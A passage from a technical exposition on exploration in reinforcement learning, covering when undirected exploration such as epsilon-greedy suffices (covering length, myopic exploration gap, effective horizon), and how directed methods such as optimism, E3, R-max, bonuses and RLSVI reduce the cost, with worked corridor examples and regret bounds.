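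Repeating actions does not help when the action labels are shuffled, as in the original Deep Sea. If a coin toss in each state decides which action is correct, any sequence of m actions is correct with probability (1/2)^m. Averaged over all possible labellings, a search that learns nothing from its failures therefore succeeds with probability (1/2)^m per episode and takes at least 2^m episodes on average, whether or not it repeats actions. When Dabney and colleagues shuffled the labels in Deep Sea, εz-greedy, which repeats its exploratory actions, did no better than epsilon-greedy.

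They also expect repeating actions to do worse than epsilon-greedy in a maze that turns every few steps, or in a grid full of obstacles that end the episode. In a large open room, or a game where the joystick has the same effect nearly everywhere, repetition takes the agent to places it would rarely reach by single random steps.

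## When is undirected exploration good enough?

Undirected exploration can take exponentially long, yet agents that use it have learned to play Atari games and control real robots. Dann and colleagues note that directed methods with guarantees for very large environments are hard to use because nobody knows how to do their computations efficiently with neural networks. Several researchers have therefore tried to work out which environments are easy enough for random actions to explore.

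### Covering every state

The **covering length** L of an exploration policy is the number of steps it needs to try every action in every state at least once with probability at least 1/2, wherever it starts. Even-Dar and Mansour proved in 2003 that Q-learning finds accurate Q-values in a number of steps polynomial in L. If the learning rate shrinks at the best speed, the number of steps grows roughly like L^4.3. If acting at random has a short covering length, an agent can therefore do so for a fixed number of steps and then switch permanently to its greedy policy.

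Liu and Brunskill analyse this kind of agent. For a random walk that never restarts, they prove that

$$L \le 8A\ln(4SA)\left(\frac{2\ln(2/\phi_{\min})}{\ln\frac{2}{2-\lambda}}+1\right)\sum_s \frac{1}{\phi(s)}$$

Here φ(s) is the walk's long-run share of time in state s, and φ_min is the smallest of these shares. The number λ reflects how easily the walk gets from one part of the environment to another. (Formally, it is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the transition probabilities.)

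Wherever the walk starts, it reaches any given state s with probability at least φ(s)/2 within the number of steps given by the factor in large parentheses. It therefore needs on the order of 1/φ(s) stretches of that length to visit s once. After about A ln(4SA) visits to s, it has very probably tried every action there. Adding up the time for all the states gives the bound.

Bottlenecks make λ small. Any split of the states into two groups has a ratio, which is the share of the walk's steps that cross from the first group to the second, divided by the share of time the walk spends in the less-visited group. The Cheeger constant, h, is the lowest ratio over all splits, and λ is at least h²/2. In a grid with four actions and two rooms of 100 cells each, joined by a single doorway between two cells, h is 1/400. Doubling the side of each room only divides h by four, so a doorway slows the walk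 but doesn't make it take exponentially long.

In the 50-state corridor, if the agent can also step back from the last state, every state has a share of 1/50 and λ is about 0.002. The bound is then 2.2 billion steps, which is far too high. A random walk gets from one end to the other and back in 4,900 steps on average, and by then it has tried nearly every action. Still, ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows only as the fourth power of the number of states, whereas in a reset chain it grows exponentially because 1/φ_min does.

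### Actions that can be undone

Liu and Brunskill also give a condition that a programmer can often check from the environment's rules. An environment has **locally symmetric actions** if, for any two states s and s′, the actions that can lead from s to s′ match one-to-one with those that can lead from s′ to s, with equal probabilities. A random walk is then as likely to step from s to s′ as from s′ to s, so in the long run it spends 1/S of its time in each state it can reach.

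If each action also has a fixed outcome, no bottleneck can be exponentially narrow. However the states are divided into two groups, at least one action in one state leads from one group to the other, so h is at least 2/(SA).

Most grid worlds satisfy the condition, because a move north undoes a move south and an agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. A hole that sends the agent back to the start breaks the symmetry. Taxi is another common test problem, in which the agent drives around a 5 by 5 grid, picks up a passenger at one of four marked places and delivers them to another. Its actions are symmetric if the agent can undo a pickup by dropping off the passenger, and the reverse. (The paper has "not invertible" at this point, but its argument needs the opposite.)

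Liu and Brunskill simplify the state of the video game *Pong* to the angle at which the ball last arrived at the agent's paddle. The angle at which the ball leaves depends only on where it hits the paddle, so the agent can send it back at any angle. If the opponent's reply is a fixed one-to-one function of that angle, the agent can get from any arrival angle to any other in one exchange, and back again in the next. This may help explain why epsilon-greedy works in *Pong*. However, the simplified game treats a whole exchange as one action, so it leaves out the problem of moving the paddle to the ball in time.

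Symmetric actions don't make undirected exploration good enough if episodes are short. Wen and Van Roy's corridor, for example, is almost symmetric, but undirected exploration still does poorly there because each episode is short. Liu and Brunskill's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes one unbroken run, with no resets between episodes.

### A better policy nearby

An agent rarely needs to visit every state. Even if the best policy is far from its current one, the agent can improve in small steps as long as a somewhat better policy is always within reach of its random actions. Dann and colleagues formalize this condition with the **myopic exploration gap**, where "myopic" means undirected.

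Let f be the agent's current Q-values, π_f the greedy policy for them, and "expl" the same policy with random exploration added. Let μ_h(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. For an environment small enough to list in a table, the gap is

$$\alpha(f)=\sup_{\pi',\;c\ge 1}\ \frac{V^{\pi'}-V^{\pi_f}}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where, for every state, action and step,

$$\mu_h^{\pi'}(s,a)\le c\,\mu_h^{\text{expl}}(s,a)\quad\text{and}\quad \mu_h^{\pi_f}(s,a)\le c\,\mu_h^{\text{expl}}(s,a)$$

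(This α is unrelated to the error tolerance in the definition of sample complexity.) The numerator is the improvement that some other policy π′ offers. The **exploration radius** c limits how much less often the exploring agent sees any situation on the path of π′ or π_f than it would by following that policy. If c is 1,000, the agent sees each of these situations at least a thousandth as often.

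The square root in α comes from the number of episodes needed to detect an improvement. Detecting a difference of Δ between two noisy averages takes on the order of 1/Δ² relevant episodes. If only one episode in c is relevant, it takes on the order of c/Δ² episodes in total, which is 1/α². In the lock with 20 choices, with ε = 0.1 and Q-values that favour the wrong action everywhere, the only better policy is the one that opens the lock. The improvement is 1 and c is 20^20, so 1/α² is about 10^26, the same as the average wait calculated earlier.

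This is the worst case for epsilon-greedy, because the radius is at most (A/ε)^H. Corollary 1 of the paper misprints the fraction as ε/A, which would make c less than 1, but the proof in the appendix correctly uses A/ε.

Dann and colleagues prove that epsilon-greedy follows bad policies in at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^2 d}{\alpha^2}$$

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here α is the smallest gap among all the Q-values whose greedy policies are bad, and d measures the complexity of the learning problem. With a table, d is about the number of state-action pairs. The theorem applies to an agent that refits its Q-values to all its data after every episode. They also construct environments in which such an agent needs at least on the order of S/α² episodes, so no analysis could improve the dependence on α in general.

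The gap α is also large when the covering length is short. If the exploring agent covers everything in L episodes, α is at least on the order of the current policy's shortfall divided by √L.

### Breadcrumbs

To show how rewards affect the gap, Dann and colleagues compare three grid worlds with the same layout and the same best policy. An episode lasts 13 steps, just enough to reach the goal without a detour. In the first grid, only the goal gives a reward. The second adds a "breadcrumb" every B steps along the shortest path, worth 1/(2H) the first time the agent reaches it. In the third, the breadcrumbs lead away from the goal into a corner. The last column of the table assumes four actions, ε = 0.1 and B = 3.

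| Rewards | Myopic exploration gap | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | ½(ε/A)^(H/2) for many bad policies | 2.7 × 10^21 |
| Breadcrumbs towards the goal | at least (1/2H)(ε/A)^(B/2) | at most 43 million |
| Breadcrumbs away from the goal | ½(ε/A)^(H/2) once the agent collects them all | 2.7 × 10^21 |

In the second grid, any bad policy misses a breadcrumb or the goal, and the agent can reach whichever it missed by changing at most B actions. The exponent therefore contains the distance between breadcrumbs instead of the distance to the goal. The figure of 43 million is still pessimistic, because it allows for noisy rewards, which this grid doesn't have. In the third grid, the agent learns to follow the trail into the corner and then has to change all 13 actions at once, just as in the lock with a decoy. Frequent rewards are commonly said to make exploration easy, but they help only if they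 always leave a better policy a few actions away, as they do in the second grid but not the third.

The regret bounds differ in the same way. With the best ε for a run of K episodes, the bound grows like K^(3/4) when breadcrumbs three steps apart lead to the goal, while the general worst-case bound for 13 steps grows like K^(14/15). To halve the average loss per episode, the agent needs 16 times as many episodes under the first bound and about 33,000 times as many under the second.

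### Actions that barely affect the next state

Undirected exploration also works well if the agent ends up in much the same places whatever it does. Let δ be the largest factor by which two actions in the same state differ in their probability of leading to the same next state. Dann and colleagues show that for epsilon-greedy

$$\alpha \ge \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{A\,\delta^{H}}}\;\big(V^{*}-V^{\pi_f}\big)$$

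If δ is 1, actions affect only the immediate reward. The environment is then a contextual bandit, a bandit problem in which the agent sees information about its situation before it chooses an action. The bound no longer depends on the horizon, and epsilon-greedy has regret of order K^(2/3), as in ordinary bandits.

The bound is useful only if δ is very close to 1. Over 100 steps, δ^H is 2.7 for δ = 1.01 but about 13,800 for δ = 1.1. When two actions lead with certainty to different states, as in most games, δ is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

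### What random play already reveals

These theorems do not show how often real test problems meet their conditions. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) investigated this in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, using 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of generated games, and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. They limited the horizon to between 10 and 200 steps and listed every state the agent could reach, sometimes tens of millions, so that they could calculate exact values instead of estimating them.

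"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" calculates an agent's average return after it takes a given action and then acts uniformly at random until the end of the episode. In about two-thirds of the environments, the action with the highest value under random play was always a best action under optimal play. The paper then compares this with the performance of PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions and explores by sampling from the network's probabilities.

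| Best action under random play is optimal | PPO learned the best policy in 5 million steps | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO therefore succeeded in 77% of the environments that have this property and in 29% of the others.

The property alone does not make an environment easy, because the lock has it too. If the lock has 20 choices, random play opens it with probability 2^−19 after a correct first choice and never after a wrong one. The correct choice has the higher value, but an agent would need about half a million episodes to notice. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore combine the property with the number of episodes needed to estimate the values accurately enough.

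They do this through a simple algorithm called GORP ("greedy over random policy"), which fixes one action of the episode at a time. For each possible sequence of the next k actions, it runs m episodes that begin with the actions fixed so far, continue with this sequence and end with random actions. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. In total this takes H²A^k·m steps, which equals H² times A to the power of

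$$H_{\text{eff}} = k + \log_A m$$

The **effective horizon** is the smallest value of this exponent for which GORP finds the best policy with probability at least 1/2. In the lock, the effective horizon is close to the real horizon, whether the agent looks one choice ahead using about half a million random episodes or tries every sequence of 20 choices once.

Suppose instead that 20 binary choices form a tree with about a million end states, and that the agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct choice until its first mistake. Random play after a correct first choice gives a total reward of about 2 on average, while a wrong first choice gives nothing, so a few episodes are enough to show which first choice is correct. The effective horizon is close to 1, although covering every state would take more than a million episodes. Giving the whole reward at the end of the episode makes no difference,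 since GORP uses only each episode's total reward.

In the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, with three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million training steps, compared with 10^25 in the general worst case. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million, as did DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration.

### How well the effective horizon predicts learning

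Laidlaw and colleagues tested several bounds against the number of steps that PPO and DQN needed. The correlations below compare how the environments each algorithm solved rank by the bound and by the number of steps needed. The typical error is the median factor by which the bound differs from the actual number of steps, and the last column shows how often the bound correctly predicted whether the algorithm would succeed. Each cell gives PPO first, then DQN.

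| Bound based on | Correlation | Typical error | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81, 0.74 | 31, 67 | 86%, 86% |
| Covering length | 0.35, 0.27 | 6.3 million, 3.9 million | 72%, 85% |
| States × actions × horizon | 0.26, 0.31 | 20, 31 | 67%, 77% |
| Worst case | 0.24, 0.15 | 7 × 10^10, 6 × 10^10 | 63%, 76% |

The effective horizon is clearly the best guide to which environments take longer. It predicts the performance of PPO or DQN about as well as the other algorithm's performance does, and the correlation between the two algorithms' performance is 0.77. Its advantage is smaller in predicting whether an algorithm succeeds at all. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each bound after seeing the results, and predicting success in every environment would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. For DQN, covering length predicted success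 almost as well as the effective horizon.

The bound in the third row is for a directed algorithm. It is often close to the actual number of steps, but it doesn't rank the environments well because PPO and DQN explore without direction. The table omits the myopic exploration gap, whose bounds Laidlaw and colleagues consider impractical and often too loose to be informative.

They also tested whether the effective horizon predicts the effect of reward shaping, using 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. These correlations are moderate, although they describe the predictions as accurate. For DQN, an older measure based on how many steps ahead an agent must plan had a higher correlation, 0.70.

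GORP fixes a sequence of actions in advance, which works only if the environment always responds in the same way. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to chance outcomes in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They gave each of the 155 environments a 25% chance at every step of repeating the agent's previous action. In more than half of them, choosing the best action on the assumption that all later actions would be random still achieved a return at least 95% of the way from the worst possible to the best. In many others, looking two to five steps ahead was enough.

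The new algorithm, SQIRL, also explores by acting at random after the steps it has already learned. But it trains a neural network to predict the values, so it can choose suitable actions in states it has never seen. SQIRL solved 69 of the environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve.

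This is good evidence that random play provides much of the information that agents need to succeed in these benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about how PPO and DQN learn, because they keep changing the policy they explore with. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned SQIRL separately for each environment, searching for the smallest number of episodes that worked. They present it as a tool for understanding other algorithms rather than a practical replacement for them.

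### Easier tasks as stepping stones

If a task has no intermediate rewards to guide exploration, learning easier tasks alongside it can help instead. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that learns many tasks at once and explores each with policies learned for the others. For each episode, the agent picks a task at random and follows that task's epsilon-greedy policy throughout.

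Their example is a hallway with N tasks, where the goal of task i is i steps from the start. Suppose the agent has learned every task up to i − 1. When it tries task i with the policy for task i − 1, it walks to within one step of the goal and then needs only one exploratory step forward. Xu and colleagues let the exploration rate fall within the episode, so that ε is 1/(h + 1) at step h. With two actions, the agent then reaches the new goal with probability at least

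$$\left(\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{i-1}{i}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{2(i+1)}=\frac{1}{2i(i+1)}$$

With 50 tasks, the agent picks the right policy one time in 50. The waits for all the tasks add up to at most 4.4 million rounds on average. Each round has one episode of each task, so this is about 220 million episodes. An agent that trained only on the furthest goal, with episodes just long enough to reach it, would need 2^50 episodes, or about 10^15.

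Xu and colleagues extend the myopic exploration gap to sets of tasks and prove that the number of episodes needed is polynomial if the set is diverse enough. For a tabular environment, their general construction uses one task for every combination of state and time step, and the tasks differ only in their rewards. In the hallway with 51 states and 50 steps, that makes 2,550 tasks instead of 50. The agent no longer needs a clever way to explore, but the designer has to supply goals throughout the environment, including in places the agent has never reached. This is easy for a robot arm that can aim for any position, but much harder when the designer doesn't know what lies between the start and the goal.

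The theory may help explain why curriculum learning, which trains an agent on tasks in a useful order, often works. Xu and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated two-legged walker to cross stumps of different heights, then tested it on 121 courses. Over ten runs, walkers trained on low stumps mastered an average of 28.1 courses, compared with 41.6 for those trained on medium stumps and 11.5 for those trained on high ones. An existing algorithm that chooses training tasks automatically also tended to choose medium heights. The experiment supports training at intermediate difficulty, but it doesn't test the theorem directly, because each walker trained on a narrow range of heights and didn't use the policy-sharing algorithm.

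### Knowing in advance

None of these measures lets a programmer calculate, before the agent starts learning, how much exploration it will need. Covering length depends on the transition probabilities, and the myopic exploration gap depends on the value of every policy the agent might learn. Laidlaw and colleagues needed a complete table of each environment to calculate the effective horizon. Anyone with such a table could calculate the best policy from it without exploring.

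Ju and Lan (2025), in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning*, raise a related objection to much of the recent theory. Many bounds contain a factor for the difficulty of exploration, such as the covering time or the time a random process takes to forget its starting point. This factor often depends on the policies the algorithm follows during learning, so it can be arbitrarily large and is unknown beforehand, yet programmers need it to decide how long the agent should explore. Epsilon-greedy removes this dependence by giving every action a minimum probability, but in the bounds that Ju and Lan review, halving the error then takes at least 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the best possible rate.

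Their method uses the data to set how long to collect experience before each policy change, and achieves the better rate. In their experiments, it used between 34 and 485 times fewer samples per policy evaluation than methods that first estimate the unknown factor. The guarantee assumes that some optimal policy itself explores the environment sufficiently. The programmer therefore doesn't have to set the exploration time, but can't use the method to tell beforehand whether an environment is easy.

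The effective horizon also leaves out generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one state to similar ones. A neural network may learn much faster than the measure predicts if the same action is right in many similar-looking states.

A programmer can still use these results to decide what to check, such as whether the agent can undo its mistakes, how far apart the rewards are, and whether they lead towards the goal. The agent's early experience may not help much. If it has found no reward in 10,000 episodes, the reward may be 15 correct choices away, in which case random guessing will probably find it within another 100,000 episodes, or it may be 50 choices away.

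## How does directed exploration bring the cost down?

In Wen and Van Roy's corridor, an agent whose Q-values start at 0 acts at random because failing leaves them unchanged. If every Q-value starts at 1 instead, each failure lowers one of them. Wen and Van Roy point out that this change alone reduces the regret dramatically. With 50 states, the agent then fails in at most 2,499 episodes, whereas an agent acting at random needs more than 10^14 episodes on average to succeed once.

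### Eight failures in a small corridor

Suppose the corridor has three states, numbered 0 to 2. An episode has three steps, and the agent must move forward in the first two to collect a reward of 1 in the third. Its table has an entry for each action in each state at each step. There is no discounting and the learning rate is 1. The agent always acts greedily and breaks ties by moving backward, which is the worst tie-breaking rule for this corridor.

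| Episode | Actions | Entry that falls from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | back, back, back | step 3, state 0, back |
| 2 | back, back, forward | step 3, state 0, forward |
| 3 | back, back, back | step 2, state 0, back |
| 4 | back, forward, back | step 3, state 1, back |
| 5 | back, forward, forward | step 3, state 1, forward |
| 6 | back, forward, back | step 2, state 0, forward |
| 7 | back, back, back | step 1, state 0, back |
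| 8 | forward, back, back | step 2, state 1, back |
| 9 | forward, forward, back | none (reward of 1) |

In the first episode only the last entry changes, because the earlier actions lead to states where some action still has a value of 1. In the second episode, the agent is in state 0 again at step 3 and takes the action it has not tried there. Both actions now have a value of 0, so in the third episode the value of the action that led there also falls to 0. By the end of the seventh episode, the agent has ruled out every way to continue after a backward first move, so it starts the eighth by moving forward.

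Each failed episode lowers exactly one entry from 1 to 0. Along the agent's path, the entries it chooses have a value of 1 up to some step and 0 after that. The last entry with a value of 1 leads either to the end of the episode without a reward or to a state where every action has a value of 0, so the update sets it to 0. Entries on the way to the reward have a true value of 1 and never fall.

In a corridor of N states, the optimistic agent can reach N(N + 1)/2 combinations of state and step, with two entries each. Of these entries, N + 1 have a true value of 1, so the agent fails at most N(N + 1) − (N + 1) = N² − 1 times, however it breaks ties. Random action fails 2^(N−1) − 1 times on average before its first success, which is below the optimistic agent's limit in corridors of up to six states and above it in longer ones. The optimistic agent fails less in long corridors because each entry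 it lowers rules out every action sequence that passes through it, while a random agent must find one particular sequence by chance.

In general, the starting value has to be at least as high as the best possible return. Any positive value would work in this corridor because a failure gives a return of exactly 0. But if a wrong turn led to a reward of 0.6, an agent that started from 0.5 could find it, raise that entry to 0.6 and never try anything else.

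### Optimism with shared features

An agent that uses a table has to rule out every entry separately. An agent that generalises can learn about many entries from one observation, but this can destroy its optimism. If it fits a few shared features to a hundred returns of zero, it may predict zero for actions it has never tried, just as the zero-initialised agent did at the start.

Wen and Van Roy's algorithm, optimistic constraint propagation (OCP), avoids this. It starts with a set of candidate Q-functions, for example all weighted sums of some given features. After each episode, it adds one constraint for every step. If action a in state s at step t gave reward r and led to s′, the constraint is

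$$r+\min_{Q}\max_{a'}Q_{t+1}(s',a')\;\le\; Q_t(s,a)\;\le\; r+\max_{Q}\max_{a'}Q_{t+1}(s',a')$$

where Q ranges over the candidates that satisfy the earlier constraints. To choose an action, the agent finds the highest value that any remaining candidate gives each action and takes the action with the highest of these. If the true Q-function is among the candidates and the environment is deterministic, no constraint ever excludes it, so these values are never too low.

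When the candidates include every possible table, OCP is equivalent to Q-learning with a learning rate of 1 and infinite initial values. The programmer then doesn't need to know how large the rewards are, but the agent may leave a perfect path to try entries that are still infinite. It acts suboptimally in at most S × A × H episodes, or 5,000 in the 50-state corridor.

With features, the limit on the number of suboptimal episodes is the **eluder dimension** of the candidate set, which is the length of the longest list of entries in which no value follows from the ones before it. Wen and Van Roy prove that in every episode the agent either acts optimally or determines one more such value. With K features per step, the eluder dimension is at most KH, regardless of the number of states. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee fewer suboptimal episodes in general, because for any given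 eluder dimension there are problems in which every algorithm acts suboptimally in at least that many episodes.

For the 50-state corridor with 20 features per step, the limit is 1,000 episodes. In simulations, the agent learned to reach the reward after about 900 episodes. Regret over 1,500 episodes grew in proportion to the number of features.

They also tested OCP on a task where an agent balances a pendulum by moving a cart. Every tenth of a second, the agent pushes the cart left, pushes it right, or does nothing. The reward is the time until the pendulum falls, up to one hour. Both OCP and least-squares value iteration divided the possible angles and speeds into the same 962 groups. Over 1,000 episodes, least-squares value iteration with epsilon-greedy exploration kept the pendulum up for less than two hours in total, an average of under 7.2 seconds per episode, at all three values of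 ε tested. OCP did better by orders of magnitude, even when small random forces disturbed the cart.

The pendulum result doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. The agent collects reward from the first step, so it doesn't have to search for a distant reward, and the two algorithms also fit their values differently. OCP's guarantee doesn't explain the result either. If grouping states makes the Q-values inaccurate by up to ρ, OCP loses more than 2ρH(H + 1) in only a limited number of episodes. Here H is 36,000 steps, or one hour, so with rewards of at most 1 per step the bound is informative only if ρ is below about 1/72,000. Osband and colleagues consider OCP unsuitable for environments with chance outcomes and very sensitive to inaccurate features.

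### Known and unknown states

Koenig noted that a greedy agent can abandon a good action after a few unlucky outcomes, even if its Q-values start high. The agent therefore needs to try an action several times before rejecting it.

The E³ algorithm ("explicit explore or exploit") counts these trials. It treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate its outcomes accurately. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it plans with a model of the known states. If it can get close to the best possible return without leaving them, it does so. If it can't, the best policy must sometimes leave the known states, so some plan has a good chance of reaching an unknown one, and the agent follows that plan. Each unknown state needs only a limited number of visits before it becomes known, so the agent can't explore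 for long.

Unlike edge counting, E³ plans ahead. Once an agent using E³ knows the first ten states of a lock, it makes ten correct choices in a row and reaches the eleventh.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that E³ needs a number of actions and an amount of computation polynomial in the number of states, the required accuracy and confidence, the largest reward and a time T. T is 1/(1 − γ) with discounting, and otherwise the time a good policy needs for its average reward to settle. Some dependence on T is unavoidable. In their example, the only action moves the agent to a rewarding state with a small probability Δ per step, so even the best policy takes about 1/Δ steps to get there. Earlier guarantees held only in the limit or needed special conditions, such as a button that returned the agent to the start at any time. The E³ theorem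 requires the agent to observe its state fully, and it doesn't cover generalisation between states.

R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in the same year, needs only one kind of plan. In its model, any action the agent hasn't tried often enough leads to the maximum reward forever. The agent always follows the best plan in this model, which either takes it to such an action or collects nearly the best reward from the known ones.

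### Bonuses that shrink with each visit

E³ and R-max treat an action tried once the same as one tried almost often enough to count as known. A bonus that shrinks gradually with each trial distinguishes between them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains that if returns lie between 0 and H, the average of n trials is very likely to be within about H/√n of the true value. Adding a bonus of this size keeps the estimate optimistic. If the agent picks an action because of its bonus and the action turns out badly, the bonus shrinks and the agent becomes less likely to choose it again.

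Some algorithms add the bonuses to a model of the environment and plan with it. Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, showed in 2018 that Q-learning can use them without a model. At the n-th visit to state s and action a at step h, their agent makes the update

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta_n)\,Q_h(s,a)+\eta_n\big[r+V_{h+1}(s')+b_n\big]$$

with

$$\eta_n=\frac{H+1}{H+n},\qquad b_n=c\sqrt{\frac{H^3\,\iota}{n}}$$

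Here V_{h+1}(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state, capped at H; c is a constant; and ι is a logarithmic factor. All Q-values start at H, and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Because η₁ is 1, the first visit erases the initial value. The initial values therefore make the agent try each action once, and after that the bonus keeps the estimates optimistic.

The learning rate matters as much as the bonus. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit makes each Q-value a plain average of everything observed so far, including early visits when the next state's value was still far too high. With Jin and colleagues' rate, roughly the last n/H visits count, where H is the horizon. After 1,000 visits with a horizon of 50, that is about the last 20. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with this rate, an error in one next-state value has a total weight of 1 + 1/H over all later updates,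 so passing back through H steps multiplies errors by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than 2.72. With a rate of 1/n, the total weight grows like the logarithm of the number of visits, and raising that to the power H gives a bound exponential in the horizon.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of this algorithm over K episodes is at most of order √(SAH⁵K). Jin and colleagues compare it with epsilon-greedy Q-learning whose value estimates start at zero. The worst-case regret of that method is at least of order A^(H/2), or of the total number of steps if that is smaller. Both algorithms update a table of the same size, and the efficient one adds only a counter for each entry.

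### Acting on one plausible set of Q-values

An agent can also explore efficiently using random noise if it draws the noise once per episode and in proportion to its uncertainty, as RLSVI does by adding noise to past rewards. The noise nearly averages out for an action the agent has tried a thousand times, but the estimated value of a rarely tried action varies widely between episodes, so it is sometimes the highest and the agent tries that action.

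The agent fits its Q-values backward from the last step, so if a distant action happens to get a high value, the values of the actions leading to it rise too, and the agent heads for it. To get there, the agent has to keep the same Q-values for the whole episode. Osband and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm, from 1998, did not explore deeply because it drew new values at every step. In a lock whose two actions are equally uncertain in every state, an agent that does this is back to choosing at random.

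Sampled values can need less data than separate bonuses because separate bonuses can overstate the total uncertainty. Suppose the estimates at H steps each have an independent error of size e. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, so their sum is typically about e√H. Separate bonuses of size e at every step add up to eH, as if every error had the same sign. The agent then spends time checking very unlikely possibilities.

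When values are stored in a table, Osband and colleagues bound RLSVI's regret over L episodes by a term of order H√(SAHL). A lower bound for all algorithms is smaller by a factor of √H, but they warn against comparing the two directly, because their bound is an average over randomly drawn environments and the lower bound is for the worst environment. Minimizing average regret would require the agent to consider every possible future observation before acting, and the computation for this Bayes-optimal strategy grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

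### The best possible rate

No algorithm can learn arbitrarily fast, because it takes many trials to tell a slightly better action from the rest. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, some environment with S states, A actions and horizon H makes the expected regret over K episodes at least of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\;HK\big\}$$

when each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and the transition probabilities can differ from step to step.

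Their example has one state that gives a reward of 1 per step and another that gives no reward and has no exit. At every step in the rewarding state, each action has a probability of about 1/H of sending the agent to the other state. For one action, this probability is lower by about x/H². An agent that chooses wrongly throughout an episode loses about x in reward, since each of the H mistakes adds about x/H² to the chance of losing up to H. To detect the difference, the agent has to try each action about H³/x² times at each step, which takes about AH³/x² episodes for A actions. If the number of episodes K is just too small for that, x is about √(AH³/K), and the agent loses about Kx = √(AH³K) in total. Using S/2 separate copies of the problem, with each episode starting in a random one, adds a factor of √S to this loss.

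The monotonic value propagation (MVP) algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors for every K. It estimates the transition probabilities from counts, adds bonuses that account for the variance of the returns, and replans whenever a count reaches a power of two. According to Chen and colleagues, it is still the only algorithm known to achieve the optimal rate from the first episode. For Q-learning, a more precise bonus reduces the rate from √(SAH⁵K) to √(SAH⁴K) once K is large. Further refinements reach the optimal rate, but only after a long initial phase.

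The next table applies these rates to the corridor, where the number of states equals the horizon. The two middle columns show how many episodes it takes for the bound on average loss per episode to fall to half a reward, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| States | Optimistic start, deterministic: most failures | MVP | Q-learning with simple bonuses | Random action: average wait for first reward |
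|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 80,000 | 8 million | 512 |
| 20 | 399 | 1.3 million | 510 million | 524,288 |
| 50 | 2,499 | 50 million | 1.3 × 10^11 | 5.6 × 10^14 |
| 100 | 9,999 | 800 million | 8 × 10^12 | 6.3 × 10^29 |

The numbers in the middle columns are much larger than those in the first because the middle columns' guarantees cover noisy environments with returns of up to H. These algorithms may need far fewer episodes in the corridor, which has no noise and a return of at most 1. A programmer who knows that actions have fixed outcomes can use that knowledge to greatly reduce the data needed.

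For discounted problems without episodes, the guarantees have also improved since R-max. In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) give the agent a weighted mixture of its estimated reward and its uncertainty. The weight on uncertainty is close to 1 for an unfamiliar action and falls as the agent learns about it, so unreliable early reward estimates have little influence. If α is small enough, the number of steps at which the agent's policy falls short of optimal by more than α is of order SA/(α²(1 − γ)³), again without logarithms, which matches the lower bound. With 100 states, two actions, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this comes to about 2 × 10^10 steps, compared with 2 × 10^19 for R-max.

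### Trees, where no state recurs

All these guarantees are polynomial in the number of states, which helps only if there are far fewer states than sequences of actions. In the 50-state corridor, there are about 10^15 sequences of 50 actions, but they pass through only 1,275 combinations of state and step. The agent reaches the same combinations by different routes, so what it learns on one route applies to the others.

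In a tree with A branches at each of H levels, every sequence of actions leads to its own leaf. If one leaf, chosen at random, gives the only reward and nothing along the way indicates which one, the probability of finding it within k episodes is at most k/A^H, whether the agent uses bonuses, sampled values or a perfect model of every branch it has seen. As in the earlier example with a million end states, remembering which leaves it has tried only halves the search time.

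OCP's guarantee gives the same answer. For a finite set of candidate Q-functions, the number of suboptimal episodes is at most one less than the number of candidates. Here there is one candidate for every leaf, so the limit is A^H − 1. If the agent knew beforehand that the reward was behind one of ten leaves, the limit would be nine, even though the tree would have just as many states. Exploration in a tree can be efficient if prior knowledge excludes most candidates, or if intermediate rewards show which branch to follow.

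### Features that are almost right

Good features provide such knowledge in OCP's setting, where outcomes are fixed and some weighted sum of the features gives the Q-values exactly. But in 2020 Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang proved that if the features are slightly inaccurate, any algorithm may need a number of episodes exponential in the horizon.

The example is again a tree with one rewarded leaf. Each branch has a random list of d features, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d. When d is large, any two of these lists are almost perpendicular, so the products of their matching entries add up to nearly zero. If the weights for a level equal the features of one branch at that level, the weighted sum is exactly 1 for that branch and close to 0 for all the others. Choosing the weights this way for each branch on the path to the reward reproduces every true Q-value almost perfectly.

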